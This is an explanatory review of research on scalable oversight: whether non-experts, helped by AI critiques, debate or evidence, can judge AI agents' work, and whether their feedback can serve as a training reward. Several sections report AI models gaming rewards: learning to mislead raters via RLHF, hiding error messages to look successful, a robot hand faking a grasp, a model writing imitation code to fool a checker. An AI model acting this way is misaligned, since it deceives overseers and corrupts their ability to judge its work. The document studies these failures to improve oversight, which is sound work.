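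Two known biases could produce this result. Automation bias is deference to a machine, which can make people pay too little attention to evidence against its answer. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes, whatever the source of the belief. Automation bias can lead to confirmation bias, as when a manager approves an analysis because an AI produced it, then reads the charts and notices only what fits the conclusion.

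The researchers attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, and the participants' comments support this. Several people treated finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it, which can be reasonable. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and a search would expose one in five of its wrong answers but never cast doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the answer is right rises to about 79%. People go wrong when they overestimate how many errors their search would expose. A study could isolate the bias by having another group do the same research before seeing the model's answer.

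For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, compared with 55% of those it had marked as high priority. Someone who worked through the list could therefore spend most of the 20 minutes confirming details unrelated to the mistake. An assistant that helps a manager check an agent's work could likewise suggest ten sensible checks that all miss the circular label.

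The first 67 participants received a fixed payment, and those with the suggestions did slightly worse than those without (72% compared with 74%). The other 39 could earn $15 for each correct answer, and the difference disappeared. The researchers changed the instructions at the same time, so the money may not be the reason. This later group also became more confident in wrong answers after their research.

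Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Because the group was small and not randomly assigned, its results can't show that the AI's answer was useless. But they suggest that research skill varies a great deal, and that seeing a plausible answer first may hold back people who are good at research.

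### When the AI is better than the person

These results fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

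When people outperformed the AI to begin with, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Sandwiching studies fall into the second case because they choose non-experts and tasks so that the model is more capable than the person.

In one of the experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help from an AI system that was right 73% of the time on its own. In the same experiment, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help from an equally accurate system. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong, which would mean that the people who most need an assistant are the least able to use it well.

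Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. Combinations of humans and AI did worse on decisions, which include accepting or rejecting an agent's work, than on creative tasks such as writing.

These averages cover very different experiments, nearly all from before people commonly used AI agents. *Confirmation bias* also notes that the overall loss does not appear among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task in advance, and their average result was positive but far from conclusive. A manager and an assistant could divide the work similarly, with the assistant examining the code and the manager deciding whether ninety days without a purchase means a customer has left. By design, the manager would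 then defer to the assistant on the code, so someone would still have to find out how often the assistant misses a fault.

### Following randomly faulty advice

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) controlled when the AI was wrong, which makes its influence easier to measure. The study used seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

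In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, the researchers randomly set the assistant to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

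Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 80% figure probably exaggerates how often this happens. The assistant's wrong answer was the same mistake people tend to make on their own, so anyone who had already made it would also count as following the advice. The accuracy figures are better evidence because they don't depend on who chose to ask. People without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when the assistant was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, so bad advice led some people away from answers they would otherwise have got right. People with access were also more confident overall than those without (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

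In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, while the others rejected 20%. But they were also better at solving a puzzle without AI. The table shows the share of puzzles solved.

| | Without AI | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
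|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Access to a faulty assistant lowered people's scores by about 12 percentage points without the reward and feedback, and by 19 points with them. Each person did only one puzzle without AI, so this difference could be chance. Still, there is no sign that the reward and feedback made bad advice less harmful. The marketing manager would not get immediate feedback.

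The participants could have solved these puzzles with some thought, so they differ from a manager who cannot read the code. They could also ignore the assistant without penalty. Following it saved effort, which would be even more tempting for someone reviewing a forty-step trajectory.

### Telling checking from deference

A single accuracy figure can hide both the benefits and the harms of using an assistant. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles, five percentage points more than people without it. That average combines a 25-point gain when the assistant was right with a 14-point loss when it was wrong. Studies should therefore report the two cases separately.

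The benefit also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. The table applies the results of that experiment to assistants of different quality, assuming people would treat them all alike.

| Assistant's answers that are right | People without AI | People with the assistant | Always following the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 51% | 50% |
| 75% | 46% | 61% | 75% |
| 90% | 46% | 67% | 90% |

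With the best of these assistants, people would score 21 points higher than without AI but 23 points lower than by always deferring to it, mainly because they would not consult it. These estimates assume that people's trust doesn't change with the assistant's error rate. That is doubtful, because people would probably trust an assistant more after seeing it make fewer mistakes. They might then score higher overall but catch a smaller share of its errors. To find out, researchers have to vary the error rate between groups instead of extrapolating from one group.

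Asking raters for a verdict both before and after they get help shows how the help changed their judgments. Suppose 100 managers judge a flawed analysis, and 40 reject it before talking to an assistant and 40 reject it afterward. The assistant may have changed no verdicts, or it may have changed 40, with 20 managers switching from accepting to rejecting and 20 switching the other way. *Confirmation bias* recorded a third judgment, after people read the AI's answer but before they did the research, which showed that the research itself had raised their confidence in wrong answers.

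Asking raters for an early verdict may change the behaviour the study is meant to measure. Some people will defend their first opinion, while others will think harder than usual. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did worse with an AI if they saw its answer before trying the problem themselves. A separate group that gives only a final verdict would show whether asking for an early one affects the results.

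A rater judging an agent's work can defer to the agent, to the assistant or to both. The assistant can err by approving a flawed run or by objecting to a good one. A rater who accepts the flawed run and rejects the good one is probably copying the assistant. A rater who accepts both may be trusting the agent and ignoring the assistant. Only a rater who rejects the flawed run and accepts the good one has been right without the assistant's help. A good assistant may rarely make these mistakes, so a study may have to include extra examples of them deliberately.

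Deferring to the assistant gives the best results when it is right more often than the manager and the manager can't tell when it is wrong. But then the quality of the oversight depends entirely on the assistant, and people's approval is no evidence that the oversight works.

### How far the null results reach

*Confirmation bias* notes that its results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. It tested two simple kinds of help but not longer debates. Every question had two possible answers, the suggested research was of mediocre quality, and both models are now old. The paper suggests that the bias might be weaker with better methods, or with judges who find the answers easier to evaluate.

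People may be able to check more in an agent's work than in a single answer. If an assistant reports that the agent never opened a file, the manager can look for the file in the record rather than trust the assistant's opinion, much as participants in the reading task looked for a quotation in the story.

It would help less with the circular label, because the manager could confirm where the label came from but would probably have to trust the assistant's claim that this matters.

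## Do AI critiques and debate improve non-expert verdicts?

A critique gives a non-expert more information than a bare verdict, because it names a particular fault and the step where it occurred. A debate adds a second AI model that argues the other side. Both methods have helped people judge single answers in some experiments but not in others. No published experiment appears to have tested either one with non-experts judging an agent's trajectory.

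### How a critique assistant works

A critique assistant is an AI model that looks for faults in another model's work and describes them to a rater. For a trajectory, the process could run as follows:

1. The assistant reads the task description and the trajectory, including the tool results, so that it can compare what the agent reported with what it did.
2. It writes a critique of each step that looks wrong, then decides whether the step contains an error. The AI judges that Pisupati and colleagues tested worked in this order.
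3. It removes duplicates and puts the most useful critiques first.
4. The rater opens each flagged step and accepts, edits or dismisses the critique. The rater can also add faults that the assistant missed.
5. The rater accepts or rejects the whole run. A run with a real but trivial fault may still be good enough.

The assistant can miss a fault or flag a sound step. A missed fault is dangerous because a clean report gives the rater a reason to stop looking. False alarms become more likely as trajectories get longer:

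chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that the assistant wrongly flags any one sound step, and n is the number of steps. If p is 1% and the assistant's mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one step in 5% of five-step runs and 33% of forty-step runs in which every step is sound.

In the hypothetical study of 100 runs, that assistant would wrongly flag 23 of the 70 correct runs. Suppose it also finds the real fault in 24 of the 30 flawed runs, and raters reject a run whenever they accept a critique of it.

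| What the rater does | Flawed runs rejected, of 30 | Correct runs accepted, of 70 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses every critique | 0 | 70 | 70% |
| Accepts every critique | 24 | 47 | 71% |
| Accepts half of them at random | 12 | about 58 | about 70% |
| Accepts 20 of the 24 real faults and 5 of the 23 false alarms | 20 | 65 | 85% |

The assistant finds most of the faults, but accepting all its critiques is barely more accurate than ignoring them. The critiques help only raters who can tell real faults from false alarms, which non-experts find difficult.

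### Critiques of summaries and code

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gave people a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and asked them to list as many of its flaws as they could. Some also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could copy into their lists with a click. They edited only 15% of the critiques they copied.

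People found about 50% more flaws with this help. To check that the flaws were real, the researchers had writers produce some misleading summaries, each with a flaw the writer knew about. People found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the critiques valid with help and 73% without, so the additional critiques were not noticeably worse. The largest increase was in critiques of omissions, which unaided reviewers of agent work often miss.

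These people could have found the flaws by reading the text closely, so they lacked time or patience rather than knowledge. The models also seemed to recognise some flaws that they failed to put into words, and larger models were not clearly better at this. An assistant with the same weakness might detect that something is wrong with the customer analysis but be unable to tell the manager what it is.

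In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. Contractors hid bugs in AI-written programs and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The human reviewers were experienced programmers rather than non-experts, with a median of five years' experience with Python, and they spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT still caught many more of the hidden bugs than they did. On bugs that occurred naturally, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

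Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, change or delete. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's critiques, theirs were no more thorough but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The reviewers' main contribution was therefore to remove false alarms, which the manager would struggle to do.

McAleese and colleagues could also make the critic more or less cautious. They generated 28 candidate critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest score:

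score = predicted quality + w × number of passages criticised

A larger w produces longer critiques that catch more real bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. The researchers did not know which balance would help raters most. The table above suggests that the best balance depends on the rater, since someone who can't recognise a false alarm needs a critic that raises fewer of them.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

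In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested help for people who were less accurate than the AI. They asked people recruited online whether individual sentences from a chatbot's answers were factually accurate, and used majority votes of trained fact-checkers as the reference verdicts. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Sophie Bridgers described the setup as a sandwich, with the assistant better than the raters but worse than experts. The study therefore comes close to full sandwiching, but for single sentences rather than agent work.

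The assistant split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. Across 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working without help and 80.6% for their majority votes.

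Jain and colleagues then used human verdicts only where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority votes were right 71.3% of the time. Combining human verdicts on these sentences with AI verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Next, the researchers tested nine kinds of help for judging the doubtful sentences, each with a separate group of raters. The table shows how often individual raters were right. The last figure is an estimate based on the others in its row.

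| Help shown | All doubtful sentences | AI's own verdict right | AI's own verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Only the search results with quotations produced a statistically significant rise in overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right, but led them into many of its mistakes when it was wrong. Raters also relied too much on a verdict shown with a confidence score. Accuracy was lowest (64.9%) with a form of debate in which raters saw one full argument for each verdict, though this was not clearly worse than no help. The debate gave raters twice as much text to read as any other kind of help, and they may have ignored it.

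The advantage of quotations could be due to chance. Even if none of the nine kinds of help worked, there would be almost a one-in-five chance of at least one result as significant as this one. In a follow-up, majority votes with quotations were 84.5% accurate on the doubtful sentences, raising the combined accuracy to 91.3%. But people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some had more practice.

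With practice, individual raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set by a later round, and quotations no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence together made them less accurate. If a study tests managers only on their first day, help that later becomes harmful could therefore look useful.

Sending people only the doubtful cases also means that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and the reported figures imply that about 125 of them were on sentences where it was confident. The method also works only if people judge the cases they receive better than the AI does, which the manager probably wouldn't if those cases were about code.

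### The NYU code debates

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct. Supporters of debate hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, ten percentage points more than with human consultants. After debates between AI models, judges were right 78% of the time, slightly less than with AI consultants. In that study, as in the one by Khan and colleagues, the debaters had read a story that the judges had not, so debate could help simply by revealing hidden facts. The manager's problem is different, because the manager can inspect the code but doesn't understand it.

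*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to study that problem. Researchers at New York University hired five people with no programming experience as judges. Each question showed a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to pick the correct output. Judges could question the models and use a search engine.

The team ran two pilots. In each pilot, every judge did two debates and two consultancies drawn from the same four questions, for a total of ten debates and ten consultancies. The first pilot used fairly easy programs from the HumanEval benchmark, with GPT-4 Turbo arguing. The second used harder programs from the APPS benchmark, with Claude 3 Opus arguing.

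| | Pilot 1, debate | Pilot 1, consultancy | Pilot 2, debate | Pilot 2, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 8 of 10 (80%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Average probability given to the correct answer | 75.5% | 82% | 65.5% | 70% |
| Average number of turns | 5.5 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| Average number of searches | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Debate did worse than consultancy in both pilots, but the samples were tiny. Across the two, judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

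Both mistakes in the first pilot came from the same program. It looked like code for writing a number in another base, but it subtracted where it should have divided. Given 8 and base 3, it returned 222 instead of 22. A judge who understood the program's purpose but missed the bug could easily choose the wrong answer.

The researchers abandoned the experiment because the models argued too badly for wrong answers. They wanted to imitate a superhuman AI that can exploit a judge's ignorance, so a dishonest consultant should often succeed, and they had included consultancy partly to check whether it did. If judges are right 90% or 100% of the time with a consultant, debate has almost no deception to prevent.

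Some of the dishonest arguments were absurd. One program counted the sentences beginning with the word "I" in the input "Hello world". The consultant argued that the answer was 1 because the phrase met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical way. In a debate about another program, a model called its own answer implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. Harder questions reduced that problem, but the honest models also made more mistakes on them.

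The second pilot had an even more basic weakness, since its averages imply that only two of the ten consultants argued for the wrong answer and that neither persuaded the judge. The one wrong verdict must therefore have come after a consultant argued for the right answer. On average, judges gave the correct answer a probability of 66% when the consultant argued for it and 88% when the consultant argued against it.

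The judges did not always rely on the models. One worked through a program by hand and was fairly sure of the result. Searching seldom helped, partly because judges sometimes looked up variable names, which mean nothing outside the program. A commenter suggested that the judges could have asked both models what to search for.

So the pilots are not evidence for or against debate. The postmortem's proposed remedy is to use models that researchers have deliberately made able to mislead people.

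### Later debates with human and AI judges

In more recent studies, judges have had more trouble telling when a consultant is misleading them. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, and about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate, but went from 51% to 49% among those who questioned a consultant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after debate but went from 61% to 60% after consultancy.

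Accuracy rose after debate in the study by Carro and colleagues partly because it started low, at 41%. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have raised it to about 50%. The percentages correspond to 53 of 92 people answering correctly after the debate, which is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones brought accuracy to 65%.

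AI judges did not show the same pattern. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. Researchers who use a weaker model in place of a human judge may therefore draw the wrong conclusion about people.

That caution applies to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), where every judge was a model. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A weaker model, the judge, could see the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was correct. In the main baseline, a form of consultancy, the judge heard arguments only from the proposer. In debate, it also heard from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the proposer. Other versions stopped after the opening statements. The tasks were 976 programming problems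 and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which penalises a judge for giving the same verdict every time. For each type of solution, correct or incorrect, the calculation is:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and flawed runs. In the invented study, accepting all 100 runs gives 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because the F1 is 82% for correct runs and zero for flawed ones.

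| Debater and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, could be chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, could be chance |

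In the three pairs where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so one independent critique could replace a full debate with fewer resources. Adding a second consultant did not have the same effect in the programming tests, so extra computing power alone does not explain the benefit.

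Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. It did not help in the other two, where neither condition held. The study therefore cannot separate the effects of the two conditions, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Among the correct verdicts that researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate, when it tended to summarise what the critic had said.

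The first condition should be easy to meet when the judge is a marketing manager, because a good AI critic has far more expertise in predictive models. The second is harder to meet, because a model judging code can work through an example itself, but the manager has no comparable way to test a technical claim.

### Critiques of long trajectories

A critique that points to step six can save the manager a lot of reading. But McAleese and colleagues tested short programs and did not investigate bugs spread across many lines.

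Faults in trajectories are often spread across several steps. Using purchase dates to build a "lost customer" label at step six may be defensible, and so may using them to make predictions at step twelve, but doing both makes the analysis circular. An assistant that examines one step at a time could miss this, and one that flags only step six could leave the manager wondering what is wrong with it.

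The assistant therefore needs to see the whole record. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's later code reviewer worked significantly better when it could see a whole project than when it saw only the latest change. Over 80% of developers' reactions to its reviews were positive. However, these developers can read code, and their reactions measure satisfaction rather than how often the reviews were right.

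Raters must be able to interpret the right step as well as find it. Even some of the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues produced evidence of a defect without recognising what it meant. In the fact-checking study, raters could understand a quotation without the AI's explanation. The manager would understand much less from a line of code, and so would need the kind of explanation that made the fact-checkers rely too heavily on the AI.

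A better critique might let the manager check the technical claim. The assistant could list twenty customers with the date of each one's last purchase and the label the agent gave them. The manager would see that the customers labeled "lost" are exactly those inactive for ninety days, and could then easily understand that a model given the purchase dates can score 93% without predicting anything. The manager would still depend on the assistant to choose the right comparison, but would not have to take its word that the analysis is worthless.

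A second assistant could also criticise the first one's critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that this moves people's attention from details to general principles, which could keep the task manageable as the material gets longer. For the circular label, the disagreement might narrow to whether the agent predicted the label from the data that defined it. If the disagreement were more technical, the manager might end up with two confident claims and no way to choose between them.

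## Can non-expert feedback serve as a reward for training agents?

Feedback that is good enough for judging today's agent may be too poor to train on. If the marketing manager wrongly approves one customer analysis, the shop may waste one budget, but an agent trained on thousands of such approvals will produce more of whatever managers approve, including analyses with circular labels.

### From a verdict to a reward

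The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For an agent, it works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task several times and produces different trajectories.
2. A rater compares two trajectories and picks the better one, or scores each of them separately.
3. Developers use these judgments to train a reward model, an AI model that predicts how raters would judge a trajectory and turns the prediction into a number.
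4. The agent makes many more attempts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.
5. Raters judge some of the new attempts, because the agent now behaves differently, and developers update the reward model.

Developers need the reward model because training takes far more attempts than people could judge. For comparisons, it usually rests on this formula:

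probability that a rater prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r is the reward. If A and B have equal rewards, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%, and if A's reward is two points higher, it is 88%. Developers fit the rewards to raters' choices. So if 88% of managers prefer a circular analysis with a stated accuracy of 93% to a sound one with 74%, the circular analysis will get a reward about two points higher, just as it would if it were the better analysis.

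### Why consistent errors do more harm

Suppose an agent can analyse customers with a proper method, which gives a sound result 60% of the time, or with a circular label, which never does. At first, it uses the circular label in 5% of runs. A careless manager gets a random one in five verdicts wrong. A careful manager gets every verdict right, except that they always accept results based on a circular label.

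| | Proper method | Circular label |
|---|---|---|
| Sound analyses | 60% | 0% |
| Approved by the careless manager | 56% | 20% |
| Approved by the careful manager | 60% | 100% |

At first, the careful manager misjudges only 5% of runs, compared with 20% for the careless one. But an agent trained on the careful manager's verdicts earns the most approval by always using the circular label, so it ends up with every run approved even though none are sound. An agent trained on the careless manager's verdicts would still earn more approval by using the proper method.

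Random errors are less harmful because they don't depend on how the agent works:

share of runs approved = b + (a − b) × share of runs that are sound

Here a is the chance that a rater approves a sound run, and b is the chance that they approve a flawed one. As long as a is larger than b, the agent can raise its approval rate only by doing more sound work. This holds even for the unassisted raters in the hypothetical study of 100 runs, who approve 86% of sound runs and 67% of flawed ones. An agent could learn from their approvals, though slowly, if their errors were random, but real raters' errors are not, because some kinds of flaw are much harder to see than others.

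Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by using a deliberately faulty automatic checker to train small language models to add and subtract decimals. Moderate random errors and consistent rejection of correct answers in a particular format slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Consistently accepting wrong answers was worse. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model began writing imitation code with a made-up result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", the model kept most of its arithmetic ability but stopped improving too early.

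This collapse can happen even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start, so a false acceptance rate measured before training doesn't predict the effect of training on the same raters' judgments. False acceptances also deserve more attention than false rejections, because they did much more damage for the same total amount of error in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), where models rewarded their own answers.

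*Checking the Checkers* (2026), which brings together research on faulty rewards, reports that consistent errors act much like random noise when a model cannot exploit them. But an agent could easily exploit the manager's blind spot, since the coding agent in the attrition study by Ma and colleagues built circular labels without any reward for doing so. *Checking the Checkers* also cites a result in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made a model worse than when it started, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. Those thresholds may not carry over to human raters or other tasks.

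### Backflips and a robot hand

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that training agents on human feedback can take little human time. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and then compared pairs of clips from simulated robots or video games. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds. On the robotics tasks, agents trained on about 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

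Anyone can see whether a robot has flipped over, so the contractors were not non-experts in the sandwiching sense. Short clips also work better for judging a robot than for judging a data analysis. A rater who saw only a short part of the customer analysis could easily miss the circular label, because it depends on two separate steps.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This accounts for occasional lapses in attention, but not for raters who are consistently fooled. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), for example, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters knew what grasping looks like and only needed a better view, which the researchers provided by adding thick white lines to the picture to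 help them judge depth.

### A disputed experiment on persuasive errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in text and code. Their models either answered questions about long stories and argued for each answer, or wrote programs. Human judgment was too expensive to use directly during training, so automatic substitutes supplied the reward. For the stories, the substitutes were reward models based on either earlier human judgments of such arguments or public votes between chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because the programmers in the study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

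People then judged answers from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program. Both groups were short of time rather than knowledge and judged single answers, so this was not a full sandwiching study.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
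|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, earlier judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, public votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. Their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs became harder to read but could pass all the tests a student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the ones from before training, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people far less often.

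Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). In the story task, the reward models had no access to the story. The training code also cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The answering model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could improve little except how persuasive the arguments were.

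Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on public votes with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer stagnated while the reward went up. They did not repeat the human study or the other version of the story task. When they used the newer model with cut stories, it learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the cuts alone may not explain the original result. Cut texts were a milder problem in the programming task, where about a third of the task descriptions were cut short.

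A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to consult it, and they note that cutting long texts is common in training. The first point is reasonable, because a manager who cannot read code is in much the same position. But a sandwiching study needs a model that can do the task, and a model that sees only the beginning of the story usually can't. The percentages above are therefore poor estimates of how much ordinary training would mislead people.

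### When raters see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied the problem mathematically. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log of its commands. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. An empty log could then mean that the installation failed silently or that the agent never tried. The rater judges the run by what probably happened:

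apparent value of a run = average value of everything that could have produced the log, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is

Training on the rater's choices increases the apparent value of the agent's work, whether or not the true value rises too. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −9 and no attempt 0. If half of all installations succeed, an honest attempt averages 2.5 points, and one that hides errors averages 0.5.

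If the rater sees an empty log and thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, the rater values the log at −1.8 points. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1.8) = 4.1 points, more than an honest attempt. In this example, the agent would be rewarded for hiding errors unless raters thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 56%.

More suspicious raters can cause a different problem. If they doubt that a silent installation succeeded, the agent may fill the log with unwanted detail to convince them. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which the agent gives up some real performance to stop raters from underestimating its work. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better by making raters overestimate its work. Lang and colleagues prove that if training on the rater's view produces an agent that is not truly the best, that agent must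 show at least one of these behaviors compared with a truly best agent. The proof assumes that a given run always produces the same log and that raters make unlimited comparisons according to their beliefs.

Lang and colleagues also ran small simulations with an artificial rater. Standard training never found the best behaviour in four test cases, while a version that accounted for what the rater could see found it in three, though they attributed one of those to luck. The method also requires developers to know what raters believe about the hidden part of the work, which would be hard to establish with real people. Showing the manager the full trajectory would remove the hidden part, but the manager would still have to guess what the code did.

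Raters can also judge the visible result correctly and still not help the agent improve. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) had an agent write code for a 3D scene with a house, trees and cars. One person commented on the finished picture without seeing the code. The scene had to contain all the objects at sensible sizes, standing on the ground and not overlapping. Wang and Wang tried general instructions, numerical limits and detailed algorithms in ten runs each, and none of the 30 runs met all the requirements.

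In one sequence, the code treated the ground as an obstacle. Every position for a tree then counted as a collision, so the program ran out of time and left out the trees and cars. After the person reported missing objects, the agent changed the code to place them but removed the check for collisions with the house. After the person reported that objects overlapped, the agent made the code check for collisions with everything again, and the trees and cars disappeared. The person's comments were accurate, but they described symptoms that could have several causes.

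Wang and Wang then told the agent to leave the ground out of its collision checks. It succeeded within three rounds in each of three new tests. The comparison is slightly unfair because the earlier groups had only two rounds, and the study used one task, one evaluator and one family of models. The hint also had to come from someone who understood the code.

The feedback consisted of comments, so the study doesn't directly test training on a reward. A reward can train an agent without anyone diagnosing its mistakes if some attempts succeed, because the training algorithm can reinforce those attempts. It can't do this if all the attempts fail and get the same score.

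### Asking about the website before building it

Non-experts can usually say what they want more reliably than they can judge code, so Zhou and colleagues ask users what they want. A user gives a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing website, and an AI model divides the project into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the user picks or ranks a few options, or replies "don't care" or "don't know". The model summarises the answers, revises the remaining questions and then writes a requirements document.

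The comparison covered 37 test cases based on real websites. The scores show the share of the user's intended requirements that the document met.

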